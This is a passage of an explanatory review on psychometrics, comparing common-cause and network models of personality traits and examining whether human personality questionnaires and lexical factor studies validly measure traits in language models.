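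The equivalence extends beyond three traits. Epskamp and colleagues show it for yes-or-no items using the Ising model, which physicists developed to explain magnetism. In this model, each item tends to take the same value as its neighbours, as particles in a magnet do. The model gives every pattern of answers exactly the same probability as a standard model with several unobserved factors does. Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues (2026) review a family of such results in *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* and recommend treating the two kinds of model as complementary.

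Even someone who accepts the network can't tell the direction of influence from it. An edge between warmth and trust could mean that warmth increases trust, that trust increases warmth, or that something outside the network affects both.

### What tests on correlations can settle

Every common-cause model has an equivalent network model, and vice versa, but the equivalent may be strange, and a particular model can still fail to fit the data. If a single factor explains the correlations among four or more traits, those correlations must follow a strict pattern. If we add forgiveness to the example with a loading of .5, it correlates at .40 with warmth, .35 with trust and .30 with deference. Four traits can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two correlations in each split gives .56 × .30, .48 × .35 and .40 × .42, which all equal .168. If these products differ by more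 than chance in a real sample, one factor is not enough to explain the correlations.

Van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp (2016), in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations*, proved that when one factor produces all the traits, each partial correlation is closer to zero than the ordinary correlation but never reaches zero. Van Bork et al. (2018) used this result to build a test that rejects the single factor if a partial correlation is stronger than the ordinary one or has the opposite sign. They demonstrated the test on 14 extraversion items.

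A network with few edges predicts different correlations than a single factor does. Suppose warmth influences trust and trust influences deference, but warmth has no direct effect on deference. With correlations of .56 and .42 along this chain, warmth and deference would correlate at .56 × .42 = .24, not the .48 in our matrix. Their partial correlation controlling for trust would be zero, which a single factor can't produce. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* (2021) proposes using such differences to compare the likelihoods of a sparse network and a single factor. It also argues that equivalent models needn't be equally plausible, because a simple assumption in one can become a restriction with no clear meaning in the other.

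Epskamp and colleagues simulated 500 respondents' answers to ten items, then tried to recover how the answers had been generated. When two correlated factors had generated them, the estimated network had two dense clusters and two dominant dimensions. When a sparse network had generated them, few edges appeared and no dimension dominated. So the methods can work, at least when the answers come purely from common factors or purely from a network.

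Mutual influence can also look like a single factor. VanderWeele and Batty (2020), in *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, consider anxiety and depression, which questionnaires often fail to separate. Suppose that each month a person's anxiety becomes 70% of last month's anxiety plus 30% of last month's depression, and the reverse for depression. Someone who starts with anxiety at 2 and depression at 0 moves to 1.4 and 0.6, then to 1.16 and 0.84, and eventually to 1 and 1. Other people settle at other levels, but everyone's anxiety ends up equal to their depression, so a survey at that point finds one factor. The proof requires new disturbances to fade with time, which is doubtful for moods, though VanderWeele and Batty think it roughly reasonable for distress that stabilises by midlife. They conclude that finding several factors is evidence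 against there being only one, but finding one factor can't rule out two that affect each other.

Better fit also won't settle whether traits covary because of a common cause or a network of influences. Armanetti, Cecchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse generalized spin models of answers to questionnaires*, fitted extensions of the Ising model to eleven questionnaires. On every questionnaire, the most flexible model reproduced several features of the answers better than a five-factor analysis did. It includes a term for pairs of items that tend to get extreme answers together, whether at the same end of the scale or at opposite ends. But a respondent's habit of giving extreme answers would also produce that pattern, and such a habit is a common cause. Armanetti and colleagues note that the statistical models are not tied to one mechanism.

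### What each model predicts when something changes

The two models predict different effects from treating a single symptom. Epskamp and colleagues use the example of insomnia and feelings of worthlessness, two symptoms of depression. If the symptoms form a network, curing the insomnia should reduce the feelings of worthlessness. If depression is a common cause of both, treating only the insomnia should leave those feelings unchanged, much as cooling a thermometer doesn't bring down a fever.

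In the three-trait example, suppose the network's edges are real influences, equally strong in both directions, and the traits have time to settle. Holding warmth one standard deviation above average directly raises trust by .47 and deference by .36. Trust and deference then raise each other a little further, to .56 and .48, which are their correlations with warmth.

| Intervention | Result under a common cause | Result in the network |
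|---|---|---|
| Raise warmth alone by 1 | trust 0, deference 0 | trust +.56, deference +.48 |
| Raise deference alone by 1 | warmth 0, trust 0 | warmth +.48, trust +.42 |
| Raise the factor by 1 | warmth +.8, trust +.7, deference +.6 | there is no factor to raise |

In a network with missing edges, the effect of changing one trait weakens with distance. In the chain from warmth through trust to deference, raising warmth by 1 would raise trust by .56 but deference by only .24. If influence runs only down the chain, raising deference would not change the other two.

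The last row of the table follows from a general rule. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, prove that if a treatment acts on a set of traits only through one factor, its effect on each trait divided by that trait's loading must be the same for every trait. A treatment that raises warmth by .4 must therefore raise trust by .35 and deference by .3. If it raises warmth but leaves trust unchanged, it can't have worked only through the factor. The rule covers any outside variable, not just randomised treatments. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied it to the relation between a life-satisfaction questionnaire and later deaths, and found strong evidence against a single underlying "life satisfaction" through which all the relations ran. Such a rejection doesn't establish a network, however, because the outside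 variable may have had a separate relation to each item.

In a network model, unlike a common-cause model, an intervention can also change the strength of the edges. When depressive symptoms are weakly connected, it takes something like the death of a spouse to make a person depressed, but Epskamp and colleagues suggest that an annoying phone call might be enough when the connections are strong, because each symptom sets off the next. The person then becomes depressed abruptly, and repeated measurements may show warning signs beforehand, such as moods that take longer to pass.

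### Mixed models, and factors as summaries

*Generalized Network Psychometrics* (2016) combines the common-cause and network models in two ways. Factors can be the nodes of a network, so that agreeableness and conscientiousness each produce their own items but also influence each other. Or a factor can explain most of the correlations while a few pairs of traits are also linked directly. If warmth and deference correlated at .60 instead of .48, for example, the factor would account for .48 and a direct influence of warmth on deference could account for the rest. Raising warmth alone would then make people somewhat more deferential but no more trusting. A combined model seems more believable for personality than either model alone, but it is also harder to refute.

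A more modest view is that factors only summarise traits. Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic. A person's ability to add could be just how many of all possible addition problems they can solve, and a test samples those problems. An agreeableness score would then resemble a price index, which goes up because prices do and doesn't push up the price of bread. On this view, making someone more agreeable just means raising some of the traits in the bundle, and the score gives no reason to expect the rest to rise too. Epskamp and colleagues object that this leaves the correlations unexplained. The formal version also requires an endless supply of items, but for most traits it is hard to write more than a few dozen without repetition.

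### Objections to personality networks

The edges are hard to estimate precisely. A network of 20 traits has 190 edges, and the analyst estimates each one while holding the other 18 traits constant. With 200 respondents, an edge has a standard error of about .07, so its estimate can easily be .10 when its true value is zero. Researchers commonly add a penalty that sets weak edges to exactly zero. But as Epskamp and colleagues point out, this assumes that most edges truly are zero, and under a common cause none of them should be. A network may therefore have few edges only because of the penalty. They suggest trying several penalties and keeping the one that best predicts the answers of respondents left out of the analysis.

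Edges also depend on which traits the researcher measures. In the example, the edge between warmth and trust is .45. If we measure ten more traits that load .6 on the same factor, the edge falls to .15 under the formula of van Bork and colleagues, although nothing about warmth or trust has changed. A fair defence is that an edge always means a relation given the other nodes, but this requires the researcher to know which nodes belong in the network. *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology* argues that to put some behaviours in a network and leave others out, a researcher must already see them as belonging to one attribute. In *Passing to the functionalists instead of passing them by*, Denissen, Wood and Penke (2012) welcome the network approach but want its nodes organised around what behaviour is for, such as the needs it serves.

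Partial correlations don't remove everything the traits share, so a related complaint from Forbes, Wright, Markon and Krueger is mistaken. They worried that little would be left to interpret. *Relations between Networks, Regression, Partial Correlation, and the Latent Variable Model* points out that if everything shared were removed, a single factor would yield a network without edges. The values of .45, .33 and .21 show that it doesn't.

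Overlapping items cause a different problem. "I talk to strangers at parties" and "I chat with people I don't know" will have a strong edge between them because they describe nearly the same behaviour, not because one causes the other. Researchers can merge such items, or use a mixed model that treats them as two measurements of one node. Random error in the answers can also create false edges. If a questionnaire measures trust badly, holding the trust score constant doesn't hold trust itself constant, so a false edge appears between warmth and deference. *Modeling vulnerability and intervention targets in the Borderline Personality Disorder system* lists the assumption of error-free measurement among its limitations.

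These objections apply most strongly to claims about particular edges. Traits could still influence one another, and an experiment that changes one trait avoids several of the objections.

### Which pattern would favour which account in a trained model

Developers can run such experiments on language models far more easily than psychologists can on people. Applying the predictions to models is an inference from the psychometric work. Suppose researchers have estimated the loadings of .8, .7 and .6 across many models. They measured behaviour rather than self-reports, because in self-reports a bias toward agreeing with every item could itself be the common cause. They then train separate copies of one model, each toward a different trait.

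If training works through a common cause, the traits should move in the same proportions whichever one it targets. If training for deference raised it by .6, trust would rise by .7 and warmth by .8, so the targeted trait would move least. The models in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* scored highest on Machiavellianism whichever dark-triad trait they were trained on, which may be a similar effect, but the original models already scored highest on it.

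If traits influence each other in a network, the targeted trait should change most and the others less, depending on how closely they connect to it. Holding trust steady while raising warmth by 1 should reduce the rise in deference from .48 to .36, because warmth could no longer affect deference through trust. Copies of the model saved during training might also show warmth changing before the other two, whereas a common cause would change all three together.

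If only the targeted trait changes, the result is consistent with the common-cause model, which allows one trait to change without the others. But unrelated traits would give the same result, so it supports a common cause only if the traits also correlate across models.

The hardest alternative to exclude is that the model learned both warmth and deference from the training replies, which could produce almost any pattern of off-target change. To test this, researchers would need to teach warmth again with quite different examples, including some in which a warm speaker firmly disagrees. If deference still rises in the proportions that the loadings or edges predict, the link between the two traits is probably in the model rather than in the training replies.

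## Whether models' questionnaire answers show five or six factors

When one language model answers a personality questionnaire as many different characters, its answers sometimes group into factors similar to the human ones, but those factors mostly disappear when many models each answer as themselves. Much of the disagreement over whether human questionnaires work on models comes from this difference between samples.

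### The case for human questionnaires

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) make the best case that personality questionnaires work on language models. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, they tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

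Researchers can't find correlations in a model's answers if the answers never vary, so Serapio-García and colleagues varied the prompt. They combined 50 short biographies (one describes a person who works in an animal shelter and loves mushroom ravioli) with five ways of introducing an item and five wordings of the answer scale, which gave them 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent answered two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory, along with 11 scales for related things such as aggression and creativity. They presented each item to the model separately, so its earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

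They counted a model's scores as valid if they met four conditions:

- The items within each scale agree with one another. Cronbach's alpha and two similar measures have to reach .70.
- Each trait on the IPIP-NEO correlates at .60 or more with the same trait on the Big Five Inventory.
- That correlation exceeds the correlations with the other four traits by at least .40 on average.
- The traits relate to the other scales as they do in people. Agreeable respondents should report less aggression, for example.

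Large models with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, did best. For GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at .90 on average, about .50 higher than scores for different traits. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same-trait correlation was .84, but this was only .28 higher than for different traits, so its traits were harder to tell apart. For the Llama 2 models without instruction tuning, scores on the two questionnaires were unrelated.

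None of the four conditions requires the answers to form five factors. Serapio-García and colleagues thought factor analysis was inappropriate for these data, partly because each biography appears in 25 of the 1,250 respondents, so the respondents are not separate individuals. They tried it anyway as an exploration, but they fixed the number of factors at five, so the results can't show whether five is the right number. For GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, over 72% of the items loaded on the expected factor. For Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, the figure was below 45%, although that model had done well on the validity checks.

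The models may also recognise the test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) checked several model families for memory of the items, knowledge of the scoring rules and the ability to produce a requested score. Most models were already familiar with the inventories tested, which included the Big Five Inventory. A model trained on text that treats "talkative" and "reserved" as opposite ends of one scale can answer both consistently without having any such trait. Agreement between two well-known questionnaires is therefore weaker evidence in a model than in a person. Serapio-García also warned, in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), that a chatbot may describe itself as very agreeable and then behave aggressively in a real task.

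### Five factors in a hundred personas

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, looked directly for the five factors and did not find them. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each answer a 60-item Big Five inventory under 100 personas. No model's answers showed the pattern found in human samples, where nearly every item loads mainly on one of five components, and forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for the same trait load with opposite signs. GPT-4's answers partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items, while the other two models' answers hardly did. Without personas, the answers varied too little to analyse, even with more randomness in the output.

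On a fit index that should reach .95, the five-factor model scored .58 at best for GPT-4. It reached only .71 for a human sample on a similar inventory, so the index doesn't separate models from people very sharply. Splitting each trait into three narrower ones, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion, showed a clearer difference. The average fit rose from .79 to .90 in people and fell from .78 to .55 in GPT-4. With only 100 respondents for 60 items, though, even people would have produced somewhat disorderly loadings.

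A high alpha does not show that a trait's items reflect a single factor, because alpha goes up whenever items correlate, whatever the reason. In the same data, Llama 2 reached an average alpha of .94, above the human figure of .87, but a single factor per trait fitted its answers very badly. Sühr and colleagues suggest that Serapio-García's results looked better because the IPIP-NEO is much longer, or because the PaLM models were better at imitating a range of people.

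### Six factors in 1,710 adjectives

Ready-made questionnaires limit what a factor analysis can find, so Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, repeated a lexical study with 310 characters played by GPT-4. In the original study, Ashton, Lee and Goldberg (2004) analysed 310 people's ratings of themselves on 1,710 English adjectives and obtained the six HEXACO factors. GPT-4 also wrote the characters' biographies, with occupations roughly in the proportions of the 2021 census for England and Wales. As in the original study, Mercer and colleagues adjusted for differences in how respondents used the rating scale, which should remove much of any acquiescence.

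| Human factor | Closest factors when extracting six | Closest factors when extracting ten |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | Dishonesty | Dishonesty |
| Extraversion | Introversion | Introversion |
| Agreeableness | Disagreeableness | Disagreeableness |
| Conscientiousness | none | Unconscientiousness |
| Emotionality | none | Gendered emotionality, unsentimentality, insensitivity |
| Openness | Unconventionality, provincial (both weak) | Unscholarly, unartistic, part of unheroic |

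The factors' negative names don't matter, since a dishonesty factor is the honesty factor with its direction reversed. But with six factors, GPT-4's characters clearly reproduced only half of the human structure. Another factor, dominance, had no good counterpart in people. Conscientiousness and emotionality appeared once Mercer and colleagues extracted a seventh factor. With ten factors, emotionality split into three, one of which set "womanly" and "feminine" against "gentlemanlike" and "masculine". GPT-4 seems to apply gendered words very rigidly, since nearly all the characters who answered "ladylike" and "unladylike" inconsistently were men who rejected both.

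Mercer and colleagues preferred the ten-factor solution because it had the highest average alpha, .73. This is a weak reason, because three of the alphas in the six-factor solution were negative. Alpha can be negative when a factor has adjectives at both ends and the analyst doesn't reverse one end before calculating it. The characters' answers also looked tidier than human ones, with loadings as high as .91, compared with .66 in the original study. Part of that gap may come from the rotation. Mercer and colleagues let the factors correlate, which can push loadings above 1, while the original study kept them uncorrelated.

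A second set of characters shows how much the result depends on the biographies. Mercer and colleagues had asked GPT-4 for two positive facts and one negative fact about each person, and in this set it chose mild faults such as bad time management. The characters also had a narrower range of jobs, including 20 architects and 20 entrepreneurs. All the characters gave the same answer for each of 44 adjectives, including "deceitful", "dishonest" and "untrustworthy". Honesty-humility disappeared from the factors because a trait that doesn't vary can't correlate with anything. In the first set, where the biographies included worse faults, dishonesty was the first factor to emerge.

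*Identifying Personality Factors in Large Language Models using a Psycho-Lexical Approach* rated the behaviour of various models on personality adjectives in 400 interview-like interactions, rather than relying on the models' descriptions of themselves. Factor analysis gave five factors: antagonism, spirit, conscientiousness, negative introversion and simple-mindedness. Antagonism resembles low agreeableness and simple-mindedness may resemble low intellect, but no factor has an obvious connection to neuroticism. Because the 400 cases are interactions rather than models, the factors may partly describe how the same model varies between conversations. Still, the study did not reproduce the Big Five, even though its procedure is closer than a questionnaire to how they were first found.

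### When each model answers as itself

Developers usually want to know about the model they are releasing rather than the characters it can play. Zierahn and colleagues ran the largest test of the models themselves, covering 244 models from 49 families. They first checked whether the items of five Big Five inventories made sense for a language model. The original human items did not make enough sense, but adapted items did, so they administered the best of the adapted inventories.

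Even with suitable items, the five factors did not appear. Four of the five dimensions correlated with one another at .92 or more, making them almost indistinguishable. Among the Tsimane, extraversion correlated at .60 with conscientiousness and openness, which is unusually high for people. Zierahn and colleagues also compared models before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to give helpful and acceptable replies, and found that it shifted scores toward socially desirable traits. If some models have had more of this training than others, they will score higher on all the desirable traits, and those traits will correlate. The merged dimensions could also be interpreted as a general factor of personality.

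However, the merger is based on small differences between models, which accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. When members of a group differ so little on a trait, anything else that affects their answers can dominate the correlations.

### Separating trait from bias

The equation that Meyer and colleagues use for a single answer, x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε, makes it possible to estimate a respondent's trait level θ and bias b separately. Averaging a respondent's answers over many items removes most of the noise ε. With F as the average answer to forward-keyed items and R as the average answer to reverse-keyed items, this leaves

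F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

For example, a model might answer neuroticism items on a scale from 1 to 5, where the midpoint is 3, and average 4.2 on forward-keyed items such as "I worry about things" and 3.4 on reverse-keyed items such as "I keep my cool". Half the difference between these averages is .4, so its trait level is 3.4, slightly above the midpoint. Half their sum is 3.8, so its bias toward agreeing is +.8. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would make the model look anxious, with a neuroticism score of 4.2, while one with only reverse-keyed items would make it look calm, with a score of 6 − 3.4 = 2.6.

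To compare bias and trait across a whole sample, we can use the covariance between F and R. The constant 2m has no effect on it, so

Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

because the two terms that contain both θ and b cancel. The covariance is therefore negative when trait differences dominate and positive when bias differences do. Assuming that bias and trait are unrelated, F and R both have variance Var(θ) + Var(b), and the share of the variance due to bias is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between them.

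| Trait | r in 20,993 people | r in 56 models | r without the five models that always gave one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 | +.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 | +.57 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 | +.74 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 | +.55 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 | +.59 |

For neuroticism, the bias share is (1 + .68)/2 = 84% in models and (1 − .82)/2 = 9% in people. Across all the traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% in models and from 9% to 16% in people.

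Misread negations don't explain the result well, because the correlations hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues dropped the reverse-keyed items containing words like "not". Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, doesn't explain it well either. It should push every model toward agreement, but some models leaned toward high numbers and others toward low ones.

Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the relation between size and bias was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their bias matched the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about double it for openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues tested these models in April 2026, so newer ones may be less biased still.

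The bias share can be large because the bias itself is large or because models barely differ in the trait, which could result from training them toward similar ideals. In both cases, a factor analysis of models has little trait variation to work with.

Bias of this size could by itself make separate traits look like one. Suppose two unrelated traits are measured only with forward-keyed items, and the same bias accounts for 90% of the variance in both scores. The scores will then correlate at .90, close to what Zierahn and colleagues found. If half of each scale's items are reverse-keyed, the bias cancels out and the correlation falls to zero. So if traits still merge on fully balanced scales, there must be another cause, such as a tendency to give desirable answers on both.

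Meyer and colleagues found an effect of keying across 29 personality and risk-taking instruments, including behavioural tasks. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas ranged from .85 to .96, which would normally suggest a well-measured trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero. The higher the proportion of reverse-keyed items in a scale, the less its items agreed, with a correlation of −.95 in models and −.41 in people. In a behavioural task such as a choice between gambles, a model may prefer whichever option is labelled B, which looks like risk-seeking if B is always the risky one.

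Sühr and colleagues had measured the same bias in 2023 with a formula that equals 2b. Based on their figures, the bias was about .3 for GPT-4 and .75 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The average bias across more than a million people was close to zero. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of those people, which is high but within the human range.

### Stable profiles in two languages

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, reached a more favourable result. They gave nine models seven instruments in Chinese and English, five times in each language. Answers differed much less between runs of the same model than between runs of different models. A classifier trained on four runs identified which model had produced the fifth about 82% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When trained on one language and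 tested on the other, it was still right 73–78% of the time.

Shao and colleagues also recorded which items a model gave no usable answer to after five attempts. The share of such items ranged from 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and the pattern of missing answers alone was enough to identify the model most of the time. Models most often failed to answer items about extraversion and emotional stability, which ask about social life and feelings. Analyses that treat missing answers as random lose some of the information that distinguishes the models.

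The two studies are compatible because a bias can be as stable as a trait. Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias kept much the same direction and size within an inventory. A model that always leans toward answering 4 or 5 will be easy to recognise, possibly in two languages. To show that the profiles consist of traits, Shao and colleagues would have to identify the models from the trait term θ, without the bias term b.

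Bias cannot explain all of their data, though. Most of the models agreed with caring and fair statements and rejected cruel and domineering ones, whereas a uniform bias toward high numbers would have raised both kinds of score. The content of the items clearly affects the answers, but largely in the same direction for every model, and factor analysis can only use differences between models. Nine models are also too few to determine the number of factors, since their average profiles can vary along at most eight dimensions.

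In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) likewise found very stable Big Five scores when 22 models repeatedly answered Russian-language questionnaires. Scores for anxiety and depression symptoms varied more. But the team reported high neuroticism in almost all the models, whereas Shao and colleagues found mostly high emotional stability, its opposite. Repeating one set-up would not reveal this contradiction, which could come from the studies' different models, languages or questionnaires.

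### Why personas look more human than models do

If a single model has a constant bias, such as adding .8 to every answer whichever character it is playing, the correlations between its answers stay the same, except where answers hit the top of the scale. Across different models, the bias varies and becomes the main reason the answers correlate.

Personas also differ more in the trait than released models do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standard deviation across released models is .1 for the trait and .3 for the bias. The variances are .01 and .09, so bias makes up 90% of the total. Now suppose one of these models plays a set of characters, and the standard deviation across them is .6 for the trait and .1 for the bias. Bias then makes up only 3% of the total, and the correlation between forward and reverse averages changes from +.80 to −.95.

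The IPIP-NEO's alphas were above .90 for most traits when Serapio-García and colleagues' better models played characters, but Meyer and colleagues found almost no agreement between items on the balanced instruments, which include the IPIP-NEO. Both results can be correct because the first concerns differences between characters and the second concerns differences between models.

But variation alone would not make the traits covary as they do in people. The model must also have learned which traits people expect to find together, which it can do from text. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* derived factors from the associations between trait adjectives in language models, without using any respondents. Three factors matched those from human ratings at .89, .79 and .79, while neuroticism and openness were weak and inconsistent. Emotionality and openness were also the factors that split up among Mercer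 and colleagues' characters. These results don't show whether a model's internal trait directions follow the same pattern.

Some of the structure also comes from the biographies. Mercer and colleagues gave their GPT-4 biographies to other models, along with a standard HEXACO questionnaire, and compared the results with the characters' scores from GPT-4's adjective ratings. The correlations averaged .75 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and .71 for Phi-4, almost as high as the .77 for GPT-4. The differences between characters therefore came largely from the biographies and persisted when the model changed. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, reached only .22, so a character description produces human-like answers only if the model can follow it.

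## Whether models encode people's traits or people's beliefs about traits

When we hear that a new colleague is generous, we tend to expect them to be honest too. Psychologists call such beliefs about which traits go together an implicit personality theory, because people rely on them without spelling them out. These beliefs can be wrong: generous people might be no more honest than anyone else, and we might expect honesty from them only because "generous" and "honest" are both compliments.

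Language models learn about people mostly from descriptions of them. So if a model's traits covary as they do in human questionnaires, the model may have learned how people behave or only how people describe each other. Suppose warm people are no more deferential than cold ones, but novels and advice columns portray them as more deferential. Training a model to be warm might then make it deferential too, and a developer who relied on studies of how real people behave would not have expected this.

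### The systematic distortion hypothesis

The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued in the 1970s that much of the structure in personality ratings comes from language. According to their systematic distortion hypothesis, people who rate someone from memory can't recall how often each behaviour occurred, so they fill the gaps with descriptions close in meaning to what they do remember. For example, if they remember that a boy was talkative, they also rate him as boisterous.

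To test this, Shweder and D'Andrade compared three grids of correlations for the same categories of behaviour. One came from observers' counts of behaviour as it happened, another from the same observers' later ratings from memory, and the third from judgements of how similar the category names were in meaning. Romer and Revelle (1984) report in *Personality Traits* that, across seven studies, the memory grid correlated .75 on average with the meaning grid but only about .25 with the grid of counts.

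In 1931, Theodore Newcomb published data on 30 boys at a summer camp. Counselors recorded five kinds of outgoing behaviour as it happened and later rated the boys on them. The behaviours correlated much more strongly in the ratings than in the records. Giving loud expressions of delight or disapproval correlated with talking a lot at the table at .92 in the ratings but .08 in the records. Across all ten pairs of behaviours, the average correlation was .76 in the ratings and .16 in the records.

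Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that people differ in stable ways but denied that these differences are organised into the broad traits that raters report. If they were right, a factor such as extraversion would be better evidence about English than about the people who speak it.

### How much of the hypothesis survived

Jack Block and two colleagues objected in 1979 that the correlations between counts depend heavily on how researchers define the behaviours. Romer and Revelle developed this objection, explaining that observers usually record each act only under the category that fits best. If a boy shouts a joke across the table, they may record it as a loud expression or as table talk, but not both, so the two counts can't rise together as they should. With eight categories and eight people who each show a different one, any two categories correlate at −1/7, or −.14, even if their names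 are synonyms.

They demonstrated the effect with eight graduate students, who read 32 sentences about eight invented men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Half the students picked which of eight traits best fitted each sentence, and the others rated each sentence on all eight. Everyone then rated the men from memory.

| Grids compared | Students who picked one trait | Students who rated all eight |
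|---|---|---|
| Immediate records and word meaning | .40 | .71 |
| Memory ratings and word meaning | .67 | .63 |
| Immediate records and memory ratings | .45 | .91 |

Shweder and D'Andrade's pattern appeared in the first group but disappeared in the second. Multiplying .71 by .91 gives .65, close to the .63 correlation between memory and meaning. So word meaning may affect the ratings only when people decide what to call an act, without further distorting their memory.

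This is good evidence that the recording method can create the gap, but it can't show that real behaviour covaries. There were only four students in each group, and each invented man had a single trait, described in trait words from the start. Shweder and D'Andrade are also partly right under this explanation, because word meaning shapes even the immediate records. Semin and Greenslade, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, instead narrow the hypothesis by distinguishing trait adjectives from verbs that describe behaviour. They argue that similarity of meaning doesn't affect the verbs.

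Some overlap in meaning between trait words is harmless, as long as nobody mistakes the resulting correlation for a discovery about people. *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "punctual" and "reliable", which may both partly describe how many minutes late someone tends to be. The two judgements then correlate because they describe the same behaviour, as near-duplicate questionnaire items do.

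Leising and colleagues also say that judgements of different traits can correlate because raters like the person they are judging. Raters may like people with symmetrical faces and therefore call them both attractive and intelligent, even if facial symmetry has nothing to do with intelligence.

In *The Five-Factor Model Describes the Structure of Social Perceptions*, Srivastava considers it disproved that traits exist only in the heads of observers. But he knows of no study that recovered the five factors without relying on human perception. Even a genetic study of how the traits correlate used people's reports about themselves. He compares traits to colours, which depend on both wavelengths of light and how human vision works. This moderate position seems right, but it leaves open how much of any particular correlation comes from the people described and how much from those describing them.

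### Finding the Big Five in text

Researchers can use a language model to study the descriptions without any raters. Cutler and Condon did this in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, which found three of the human factors in language models. These models represent a word as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and two adjectives that people use in similar ways get similar lists. Researchers can therefore correlate the lists as they would correlate two columns of ratings. Cutler and Condon compared their results with human ratings of 435 adjectives, and they found much the same structure when they analysed 1,710 adjectives or about 18,000.

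*Deep Lexical Hypothesis* argues that such data can reflect the meaning of words rather than judgements of behaviour without this being a problem, because the lexical hypothesis takes the two structures to be the same. That is a reasonable assumption for studying trait words, but not for testing whether the two structures are the same.

The wording of questionnaire items alone carries a lot of information about how people answer them. Abdurahman et al. (2023) represented the wording of personality items as lists of numbers and used people's ratings of some items to predict their ratings of new ones. The predictions were as accurate as those of human judges who were paid for accuracy. This could mean that people with one trait really do tend to have another, or that people answer similar sentences similarly.

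Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) looked for all five factors in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*. They gave models 208 personal stories and asked for one adjective to describe each story's author. For each story, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each of 100 adjectives, then analysed these probabilities with a method closely related to factor analysis. Five dimensions explained 74.3% of the variance, and they matched each one to a Big Five trait.

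However, the test was partly circular. GPT-4 had written the stories while playing characters with assigned high or low levels of each Big Five trait, in all 32 combinations, and the 100 adjectives were a standard set of Big Five markers. Because the stories and the word list were both built around five traits, finding five dimensions is weak evidence that models would organise personality that way unprompted. Even so, the dimension that Suh and colleagues matched to openness mostly contrasted "anxious", "introverted" and "distrustful" with "daring", "energetic" and "creative".

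### 385 trait scales inside one model

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, by Geng, Abend, Hovy and Frermann, compares the trait directions inside Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct with human impressions of fictional characters, without starting from the Big Five. The impressions come from a website where 3.4 million volunteers gave 77.4 million ratings. For example, a volunteer might place Hermione Granger from *Harry Potter* on a scale from 1 (cowardly) to 100 (brave). The researchers averaged each character's ratings on each scale, then calculated how every pair of scales correlated across the 2,000 characters.

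For the model's side of the comparison, they built a direction for each scale separately:

1. Another model wrote ten situations in which people at opposite ends of the scale would act differently.
2. Qwen responded to each situation as a character with the trait, following a prompt such as "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning". With five characters and three attempts at each situation, this produced 150 responses for each end of the scale.
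3. A third model scored how clearly the responses showed the trait, and the researchers kept only the clear ones.
4. They averaged Qwen's activations at one layer for each end of the scale and subtracted one average from the other.

They obtained usable directions for 385 scales. They then correlated each pair of directions to produce a second grid, whose entries were in practice the cosines of the angles between the directions.

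The study compares the two grids with a Mantel test, which lists the correlation for every pair of traits in each grid and then correlates the two lists. Suppose the human correlations are .8 for warm and kind, .1 for warm and clever, and .2 for kind and clever. If the model's are .4, .05 and .1, the Mantel correlation is 1, even though each of the model's correlations is half as strong. The test therefore shows how closely the model's pattern of correlations matches the human pattern, not whether the correlations are as strong as in people.

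An ordinary significance test would be wrong here because each trait appears in 384 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. The Mantel test instead repeatedly shuffles the trait names in one grid and recalculates the correlation. If the real correlation is far higher than the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

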